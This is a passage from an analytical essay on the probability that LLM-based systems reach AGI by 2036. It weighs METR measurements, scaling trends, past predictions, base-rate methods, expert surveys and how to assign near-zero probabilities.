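METR also tried to measure the value of AI research in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compares how much people and AI agents have to spend to get the same improvement. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

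METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models achieved more per dollar than people only up to a budget of at most $3,300, above which people achieved more. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but many weren't very original. Because people had already improved the record so much, the result may underestimate what AI could do on a fresh problem.

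Outside evidence about work inside the companies is scarce and not fully independent. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days when it tested whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not think Sol could fully automate AI research, and Amodei still says models can't build their successors without people.

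Doubling the speed of research would matter a great deal before a deadline, because a missing idea that would have taken the field 15 years to find might take seven or eight, provided that experiments don't have to wait for chips. But the search could also lead away from LLMs. If Claude helped LeCun's company build a successful world model with no LLM in it, the result might be AGI, and LeCun would still have been right about LLMs.

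### If the trends continue, slow or stall

If the time horizon was 16 hours in mid-2026, reaching 2,000 hours, about a working year, would take seven more doublings. Models would get there in late 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, in mid-2030 if it doubled every seven months, and in 2033 even if each doubling took a full year. A moderate slowdown would still allow year-long software projects before the 2036 deadline. But it would leave less time for progress to spread to work that is hard to check, which matters more for a question about every non-physical occupation.

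| Meaning of "today's LLMs" | Trends continue | Trends slow | Trends stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that exist now | Little effect, because newer models produce the gains | Little effect | Little effect, though developers might work harder on harnesses for old models |
| Same recipe, larger | More likely, if size is producing the gains | Size may become too expensive before 2036 | Very unlikely if larger models have stopped improving |
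| Modified recipe | More likely, since past gains included changes of method | Less likely by 2036, but not much less likely eventually | Depends on a new idea that nobody can date |
| System with an LLM in it | More likely still, because tools and memory can add to the model's gains | Better tools could make up for part of the slowdown | Possible if another component supplies what the LLM lacks |

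If progress stalled, the cause would matter as much as the stall. If companies trained models with 100 times as much computation and those models did no better at real work, that would be strong evidence against scaling. If nobody trained such models because investors lost patience, electricity ran short, or there was a safety pause, the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall, but we would learn almost nothing about what larger models could do. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much models improve for each tenfold increase in computation, not only how much they improve each year.

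## Checking past predictions and current expert forecasts

After weighing the missing abilities and the scaling trends, a forecaster still has to turn them into a probability. People have made such judgements about AI for 70 years, and knowing how those turned out helps in making a new one.

A fair test of past predictions has to start from ones that somebody collected before anyone knew the outcomes, because either side can find a story that supports its view. Optimists often cite Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, who said in a speech in September 1933 that the idea of drawing power from the transformation of atoms was "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. In December 1942 he was on the team that started the first reactor. Skeptics can cite physicists' prediction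 that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, which has been right so far.

### How often "impossible" events happen

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of this kind for almost 20 years. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). A review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, says 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" failed to happen.

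The experts' confidence still carried some information. With three possible outcomes, an event picked at random would happen about a third of the time, and "impossible" events happened less than half as often. The scale was also coarse, so an expert who believed in a 4% chance and used whole points had to write 0 or 1. But if every 0 had been an honest rounding of a chance below 5%, fewer than 5% of those events should have happened. Rounding does not explain the result unless many of the 15% that happened had been rated 1.

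Popular accounts overstate the study's findings. The review of *Superforecasting* repeats the comparison of experts to a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues object in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the study never showed that the experts did no better than chance. It did show that specialists struggled to beat both experts from other fields and a simple extrapolation from base rates.

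Tetlock asked mostly about politics and economics, one to five years ahead, and the 15% figure depends on which questions he chose. If he had asked about a thousand absurd events, far fewer than 15% would have happened, so we can't conclude that LLMs have a 15% chance of becoming AGI. The result is still a reason not to settle on a probability of 0.1% just because an expert says "impossible" without giving an argument we can check.

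Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their minds after a surprise with how much Bayes' theorem required, given their earlier answers. Collins reports that experts who drew on many small ideas changed their minds by about 59% of the required amount. Those who explained everything by one big idea managed 19%, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. Both camps in the dispute about LLMs include people with one big idea, whether world models or scaling.

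Predictions decades ahead are harder to check, but after 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score some that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. In both years, experts estimated which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasts also covered which borders would change over the same periods. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. The finding is tentative because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time. It suggests that expertise can help with predicting slow processes whose causes people partly understand, but it is unclear whether AI research is such a process.

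The same paper describes a common error in estimating the probability of an event over a long period, which is to average the yearly probabilities. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year, and the years are independent, averaging gives 1% for a century, but the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sceptic who gives LLMs a 1% chance of becoming AGI in each year from 2027 to 2035 should therefore put the probability of "yes" on the 2036 question at about 8.6%.

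### What language models were never going to do

In a 2020 paper, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. As an example, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got nonsense back, and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Weeks before they presented the paper that July, OpenAI published results showing that GPT-3, after seeing a few examples, added two-digit numbers correctly in every test. Those results don't settle whether such a system can learn meaning, but they showed that Bender and Koller were wrong about the arithmetic.

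LeCun made a similar prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. The following year, GPT-4 could answer a question about what happens to the object. In LeCun's defence, the podcast had put the answer on the internet by then, and one correct answer doesn't show that a model understands the physics. But his prediction also applied to the many variations of the question that people have since asked chatbots.

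Other sceptical claims have held up better, partly because they were worded more carefully. Marcus's 2018 paper *Deep Learning* listed ten limits of the technology, many of them qualified with the words "thus far". Two of these limits were that deep learning had no natural way to deal with the nested structure of sentences and that nobody could fully trust its results. LLMs now handle nested sentences well, but people still can't fully trust them. The first item isn't a failed prediction, because "thus far" limited it to deep learning up to 2018.

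Four years later Marcus wrote *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* for Nautilus. His examples included a system that mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had stuck a paper label on it, and another that mistook an overturned bus for a snowplough. ChatGPT came out eight months after the article, and GPT-4 a year after it. Marcus was wrong if he meant that progress would stop, but right if he meant that systems would go on making confident, silly mistakes. In December 2022 he also correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and would not be AGI.

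The broadest claims remain open. In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (February 2017), Constantin argued that if human-level AI arrived within about a century, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough rather than from scaling up and gradually modifying the deep learning of the day. Google researchers published the transformer four months later. Constantin counted neural networks and backpropagation (the method for working out how to adjust each parameter) as major advances, and earlier network architectures as minor ones. By that standard the transformer was probably minor, in which case an AGI built on transformers would refute her claim. No such AGI exists by the stricter definitions.

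Roitblat (2025) makes a more recent claim of this kind in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He says that neither current nor foreseeable generative models can reach AGI, because people do most of the work for them by supplying well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data. The experiment with unpublished NeurIPS questions partly supports him, since people supplied the questions and the agents did badly at the decisions left to them. But he gives no end date for "foreseeable", so nobody can say when he would have been proved right.

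So sceptics have done badly when they named a particular task and better when they predicted that models would remain unreliable. They could be wrong about every task they name and still be right about AGI, because AGI requires one system to master all of them. Carlini observes that LLMs have crossed every line he might have drawn. This is strong evidence against the way he used to draw lines, but weaker evidence that LLMs will cross every line anyone could draw.

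### Deadlines that optimists missed

The optimists' record is at least as bad, and it is much longer.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | False in 1985 and still false |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer, 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | False in 1978; Minsky later said that *Life* magazine had misquoted him |
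| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten; stop training them now | Hospitals use the software but still need radiologists |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; a small service with safety monitors began in Texas in 2025 |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | False by any of the stricter definitions of AGI |

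Simon and Minsky knew a great deal about AI, so their mistakes show that even experts can predict absurdly early dates. Those mistakes are weaker evidence about LLMs. Simon's computers had a tiny fraction of today's power, and his programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. A missed 1985 deadline is a reason to distrust early dates, but it is not evidence against a method that nobody had invented yet.

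Self-driving cars show that a technology can miss its predicted date and still arrive. Several companies promised them for about 2020. Sceptics were right to doubt that date, but those who concluded that the cars would never work were wrong, because Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. Yet years after the first impressive demonstrations, the cars can't drive everywhere that people can. An LLM could similarly pass every published test of AGI long before it could replace the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation.

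### Why neither list gives a failure rate

A prediction that something will never happen has no deadline, so events can prove it wrong but can't prove it right. If we count only the predictions that events have already settled, every "never" we count will be wrong, however good the sceptics' judgement was. We should also include the "nevers" that haven't been disproved, just as medical statisticians keep patients in the data who are still alive when a study ends.

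People remember predictions with deadlines mainly when they fail. Simon's 20-year prediction is famous because it was so wrong, while a correct prediction that translation software would improve within five years would get little attention. Sceptics also tend to repeat Minsky's mistake and optimists Rutherford's, so the failures a reader knows about depend on which side they learned the history from.

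One remedy is to start with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, which the research group AI Impacts compiled in August 2019, collects published arguments that existing techniques, without "qualitatively new ideas", will not produce AI that performs as well as people. GPT-2 was the leading language model at the time, so hindsight about later models could not influence the selection. But the list contains only one side's arguments, and most of their conclusions will stay open until somebody builds human-level AI. Even then, people would have to agree on whether reinforcement learning on written reasoning was a qualitatively new idea.

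Forecasting contests are better, because they fix the wording and the date in advance. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's progress on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament for the probability that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier contests) gave an average of 2.3%, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025.

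These forecasters were not hostile to AI and had good reasons to be careful about their reputations, yet they predicted much slower progress than occurred. That should worry anyone who gives a low probability because such fast progress feels impossible. However, both examples concern mathematics with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most, and the forecasts about self-driving cars predicted progress that was too fast. It is reasonable to expect more surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks and more delays in turning good scores into reliable work.

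### What 70 years without AGI imply

A base rate can give a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's feeling about LLMs. The simplest one uses the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the rule gives the next trial a probability of success of

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if, before the first trial, every success rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. Suppose each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI its name, was one trial. After 70 failures, the probability of success in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. It falls slightly with each further failure, so the probability of ten more failures is

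71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

That leaves a probability of 10/81, about 12%, that somebody builds AGI within ten years.

The trouble is what the rule assumed at the start. With no trials behind it, it gives ½, so in 1956 a believer in the rule would have thought AGI as likely as not within a year. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to repair this in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He chose a lower first-year probability by looking at how often ambitious research projects succeed, and settled on roughly 1 in 300. If the first-year probability is 1/*k*, the probability of success in the next *m* years after *n* failures is

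*m* / (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case *k* = 2. With *k* = 300, the probability for the next ten years falls from 12% to 2.6%.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for a trial, because far more people work on AI now than in 1970. In an invented example, if the next ten years see twice as much research as the past 70, and the past still counts as 70 trials, the next decade counts as 140. The probability then rises to 28%, even with *k* = 300. Davidson tried several such measures, including available computation, and estimated a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

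Both methods ignore what the research has found. Laplace's rule would give the same 12% if the best language model today were no better than GPT-2, and it would give 12% to any other goal, even an impossible one, that people had pursued for 70 years without success. The 12% also covers AGI of every design, so a forecaster has to subtract the share for machines without an LLM before applying it to the 2036 question. These figures are most useful to someone who has not yet looked at the evidence, and a forecaster who starts from them should expect to revise them.

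### Waiting for the next transformer

People often argue that AGI is far away because LLMs can't become AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. He asks how big the new idea would have to be if AGI needs a new paradigm. LeCun thinks AGI may well come from deep learning without LLMs, so the missing advance seems to be about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may require an advance as large as deep learning.

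Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the typical wait for its equal would be nine more years. To get other probabilities from the rule, suppose that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Let *T* be the time since the last one. The next one arrives within a time *t* only if at least *T*/(*T* + *t*) of the gap has already passed, and for a random moment the probability of that is

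1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*).

With *T* = 9 and *t* = 3, this is 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes *T* = 16, and the probability then reaches 25% after a little over five years. He concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still give that paradigm a 25% chance of appearing in the next three to five years.

Alexander answers two objections. The first is that new ideas might become harder to find. He thinks the rapid growth in the number of researchers at least makes up for this. The second is that a new idea might take years to exploit, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He replies that most of those years went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computing power to train a promising new design at full size almost at once.

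The second reply seems too quick. Researchers have worked on world models for years, and companies with enormous data centres could have scaled them up, yet Cameron still compares today's to GPT-2. A new design may need data that nobody has collected, or years of small fixes before it works on a large scale. AGI might also need two advances as big as the transformer, or a kind of advance that researchers have never made.

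The rule's estimate also depends on which past advances one considers equally large. Alexander's list of landmarks goes from the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with several layers) in 1967 straight to modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1977 would have expected even odds of another landmark by 1987, but the next one on his list came in 2010. Constantin counts backpropagation, which she dates to 1974, as a major advance and architectures as minor ones. If AGI needs an advance as large as backpropagation, *T* is 52 years, and the chance of such an advance reaches 25% in about 17 years instead of three.

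| What happens | Assumption | Probability within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI of any kind | Laplace's rule, one trial a year | 12% |
| Somebody builds AGI of any kind | First-year probability of 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| Somebody builds AGI of any kind | The same, with twice as much research in the next decade as in the past 70 years | 28% |
| An advance as large as the transformer | Nine years since the last | 53% |
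| An advance as large as deep learning | 16 years since the last | 38% |
| An advance as large as backpropagation | 52 years since the last | 16% |

Even the lowest of the waiting-time figures is enough to support Alexander's main point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives a 20% probability to an LLM becoming the first AGI by 2036 and 15% to another design doing so. LeCun then convinces her that LLMs can't become AGI. She should rule out the 20% and divide the other design's 15% by the remaining 80%. Her probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 35% to about 19%, which still isn't remote.

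For the 2036 question, though, a new paradigm supports a "yes" answer only if developers build it into an LLM or a system that depends on one.

### What the experts were asked

The survey that sceptics cite most often is in the March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Both The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a finding about language models. But the question covered every current approach, including the ones LeCun prefers. It was also only about scaling, so a respondent could expect a modified LLM to reach AGI and still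 answer "very unlikely".

"Unlikely" doesn't mean zero either. One respondent might use the word for 30% and another for 1%, and the survey didn't collect numerical probabilities. If everyone in the 76% meant 20%, the result would be compatible with a substantial chance that scaling is enough.

Live Science presents the 76% as a share of all 475 participants, but respondents could choose which themes to answer, and many skipped most of them. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* gives 36% for its own theme. If between 31% and 55% answered the questions on AGI, the 76% comes from about 150 to 260 people. These people also chose the topic themselves, and the chapter on embodied AI warns about this kind of bias.

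About two thirds of the 475 worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students. Academics have less money at stake in LLMs than OpenAI's staff do, but many work on alternatives that would attract more funding if LLMs reached a limit. Tetlock and colleagues write that specialists similarly have career reasons to exaggerate the importance of what their own profession knows.

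Another answer suggests that the scepticism extended beyond LLMs. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. That view would rule out most of LeCun's designs along with LLMs. It might not rule out GPT-6 Astra with a code interpreter, since the programs Astra writes are symbolic, and over 60% of respondents thought human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

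The survey is also old for this field. Some respondents told Live Science that scaling had stalled and cited the absence of GPT-5 as one sign, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organize the report, said that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. The gains have been expensive, but "incremental" is hard to reconcile with the later results in mathematics and software.

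Surveys about when AGI will arrive give a different impression because they don't cover how anyone will build it. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that, of 231 experts surveyed in autumn 2023, 49% thought it unlikely that there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI existed, and 45% thought it likely. These results don't contradict the AAAI survey, since an expert can expect AGI by 2040 and also expect it to need new methods.

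The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using the demanding definition based on every non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.25 gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying medians isn't strictly valid, but the result implies a chance somewhat below 20% by 2036. That figure includes systems without an LLM.

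This panel may be expecting too little progress. When the survey began, the experts' median forecast for the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel has also been raising its estimates. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average rose by 0.2 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. If forecasters keep revising in the same direction, their earlier revisions were probably too small.

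The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the choice of experts. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later. The researchers evidently had no consistent view of the distant future, so a single date from such a survey needs a wide margin of error.

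Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their answers at any time. In 2020, their median forecast put the first general AI system about 50 years away. By the end of 2024, the median had moved to 2031, even though the criteria still included assembling a model car. Anyone can join the site, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in the question. It is hard to see how both medians could have been sensible, since forecasters moved the date by about four decades in response to four years of news. The next large move could be in either direction.

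None of these questions separates LLMs from other routes to AGI. A survey could ask each expert for the probability of AGI by 2036, and then for the probability that, if AGI arrives by then, replacing the system's LLM with a pre-2024 model would stop it from qualifying as AGI. Multiplying the two answers would give the probability that sceptics and optimists disagree about. The separate answers would also show whether an expert who says "LLMs are a dead end" means that AGI is distant or only that it will come from a different approach.

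## Arriving at a number and revising it

Someone who has weighed all this evidence still has to turn it into a number. A good way to start is to ask what would follow if the strongest argument for one's own view were wrong.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that the report can only give the probability on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is

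P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

An argument that something is impossible makes the first term zero but doesn't affect the second. That is why the sceptic who was 95% sure of such an argument still had to allow a 1% chance of success, which is the 5% chance that the argument fails multiplied by the 20% chance of success if it does. To get below 0.1% with the same 20%, the sceptic would have to be more than 99.5% sure of the argument. The more likely success would seem without the argument, the more confidence is required.

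| Chance of success if the argument fails | Confidence in the argument needed to get below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 20% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99.8% |

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often published work is wrong. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals don't retract every flawed paper, so the true error rate must be higher. Another study checked a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. A disputed proof about the future of a technology probably deserves less trust than an average paper.

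A reader can judge an argument by estimating separately how likely its theory, its model and its calculations are to be adequate. LeCun's argument that errors accumulate uses ordinary probability theory, and its calculations are correct, but its model is doubtful because it assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Someone who gave the theory 99.9%, the calculations 99% and the model 90% would be only 89% sure of the whole argument, and 90% is generous for a model that experiments have contradicted.

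Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubts about an argument may lower the probability as easily as raise it, but when an argument puts the probability near zero, almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. An optimist who is 80% sure of an argument that makes AGI 95% likely, and would say 15% if the argument were wrong, should end up at 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 79%.

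A sceptic can also reduce the remaining doubt with a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. If the chance of success in that case is 20%, the overall chance is 0.05%. This is a legitimate way to reach a near-zero number, but if the two arguments share a doubtful assumption, both fail when it is false. For instance, the argument about one pass and the argument about accumulating errors both become much weaker once a model can write down intermediate results and check them.

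Some estimates remain near zero even after all this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. In response, it quotes another physicist, Lisa Randall, who said in a different context that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" if the underlying assumptions are much more uncertain. Her remark is a good reason to ignore Mangano's figure, but not to expect a disaster. A flaw in the safety argument would not by itself make the collider dangerous, so P(X | not A) may still be extremely small. For LLMs, P(X | not A) is likely to be larger, because they have been improving for years.

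### Confidence inside and outside a model

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) uses an election to make the same distinction. If a model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, a reader who knows nothing else about the race should be much less confident that the incumbent will win, because the chance that the model has a bug or a bad assumption is far higher than one in a billion.

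Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, published shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, explains why its model gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. A more conservative assumption would have lowered this to about 95%. The post also warned that probabilities above 90% are difficult to estimate. FiveThirtyEight gave her a 60–70% chance. Clinton lost, which was at least 15 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the consortium's. One election can't show that 98% was unreasonable, but this result is strong evidence for trusting FiveThirtyEight's model over the consortium's.

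People can take this advice too far. In the forum exchange *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, the participant komponisto complained that worries about overconfidence had intimidated him into abandoning a reasonable estimate. He had studied the case of Amanda Knox, an American student convicted of murder in Italy, and put the probability of her guilt at 0.001. (Italy's highest court later acquitted her.) He thought 0.1 or 0.3 was reasonable for people who had read about the case for a few minutes, but not for someone who knew it in detail.

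Alexander replied that he doubted anyone could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once. He had just gotten two of ten quiz questions wrong after giving each answer a 96% chance of being right. Another participant observed that someone with a calculator could probably sort the first thousand odd numbers into primes and non-primes with at most one error. A person can therefore be 99.9% sure of something, provided they can tell the obvious cases from the contested ones.

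This seems the right test for a near-zero claim about LLMs. Detailed knowledge can justify a probability of 0.1%, but judging what LLMs can become looks much more like judging a contested trial than checking whether 91 is prime. Experts who have studied the question for years disagree, and forecasters have repeatedly misjudged how fast LLMs would improve.

### How ten likely steps become an unlikely result

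A person can also reach a tiny probability without proof, by listing everything that has to go right and multiplying the chances together. If ten independent steps each have a 60% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6%. At 80% each, it is 11%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the most careful argument of this kind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both believed that AGI would probably come eventually. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labour.

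| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
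| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The two men concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a low number. They name two mistakes that would make their method unfair, and deny making either.

The first is to overlook how the steps depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is either easy or hard to build and that both are equally likely. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 25% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 60% chance. But the chance that all ten succeed is

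0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 30%,

or about 50 times the 0.6% that independence would imply. The later steps are much more likely once the earlier ones have succeeded, because each success suggests that AGI is easy.

The other mistake is to ignore alternative routes. If each of ten steps can succeed in either of two independent ways, and each way has a 60% chance of working, the chance that all ten steps succeed is 17%.

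Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that their steps are generic enough to cover most routes and that they did estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. In a world on its way to AGI, for instance, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster, but also expect a higher risk of war and regulation. They have a serious point, since dependence between steps can lower the result as well as raise it.

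Their 16% for the price is less convincing. They got it by combining a very wide range of guesses about how much computation AGI needs, centred on the human brain, with a forecast of how much better chips will become. But the estimate assumes that somebody has already found algorithms that work and a fast way to train them. Researchers usually find out whether a method works by running it, so if they have succeeded, AGI probably doesn't need an unaffordable amount of computation. Fast training may not even be necessary, because a company can train a system slowly and then copy it.

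Most of the ten steps also matter less for the 2036 question, which doesn't require robots or enough AGIs to transform the economy. Without those two steps, the product rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. The question also allows a system to cost up to five times as much as human labour, and Redwood Research estimates that for software tasks it would cost far less than a person. Raising the probability of the price step from 16% to 60% as well would bring the product to about 5%. These figures are rough, because each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded, and the probabilities still refer to 2043 and to AGI of any design.

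The last five steps have a combined probability of 38%. A war that stopped AI research for 20 years would make "yes" unlikely by any deadline, but it would not show that LLMs lack anything. The 0.4% is therefore only partly evidence about LLMs, because it also includes the risk of an invasion of Taiwan.

Optimists can also misuse arithmetic to get a probability that is too high. If they list ten ways of supplying what LLMs lack, give each a 20% chance of working and treat them as independent, they get an 89% chance that at least one works. But if all ten depend on solving the same problem, such as learning without forgetting, the true figure may be close to 20%.

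### An exchange about one chance in a thousand

In October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued in a forum post that the probability of AGI by 2032, by any route, was well below 0.1%. Bouchard considered it less likely than Jill Stein winning the 2028 US presidential election as the Green Party's candidate, and was more than 95% confident in this estimate.

Most of the post was about LLMs. Bouchard argued that benchmarks mostly test what software can grade, that companies were getting little benefit from LLMs, and that scaling was running into limits. One METR experiment had found that programmers were 19% less productive with an AI coding tool. Bouchard expected a better approach to replace LLMs eventually, but thought it extremely unlikely that even an idea discovered soon could go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

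An AI safety researcher who replied also believed that LLMs would not become AGI, so this commenter skipped most of the post and attacked only the claim about seven years. In 2018, LLMs were the subject of a few papers that almost nobody had heard of. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, and they could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who had predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. The next approach could develop even faster, since researchers now have far more computing power and better software. The commenter would not have objected to "less than 20%", but considered 0.1% far too confident.

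Bouchard answered the comparison well by pointing out that LLMs still weren't AGI after those seven years, and that even people who expected them to become AGI thought it would take at least two more. The example shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that seven years are enough to reach AGI. Other examples suggest a longer wait. By Bouchard's count, 41 years passed between the invention of backpropagation and AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning. LeCun, who isn't pessimistic about his own design, said in 2024 that reaching human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Bouchard also pointed out that researchers with unusual ideas have trouble getting funding.

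The commenter replied that Bouchard was now defending a different claim. These examples make it plausible that a new approach would take more than seven years, but to call seven years extremely unlikely, Bouchard would have to show that it is far outside the normal range. The commenter also questioned when to start counting. Somebody may have published the right idea ten years ago and been improving it in obscurity ever since, so most of the wait may already be over.

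Bouchard eventually acknowledged that the estimate was an intuition from watching progress in AI, and said that nobody could know whether anyone had already found the right idea. That uncertainty makes 0.1% harder to defend. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has found the idea or soon will, and a 5% chance that the idea, once found, leads to AGI by 2032. Both numbers are invented and fairly low, but their product is 0.5%, five times Bouchard's limit.

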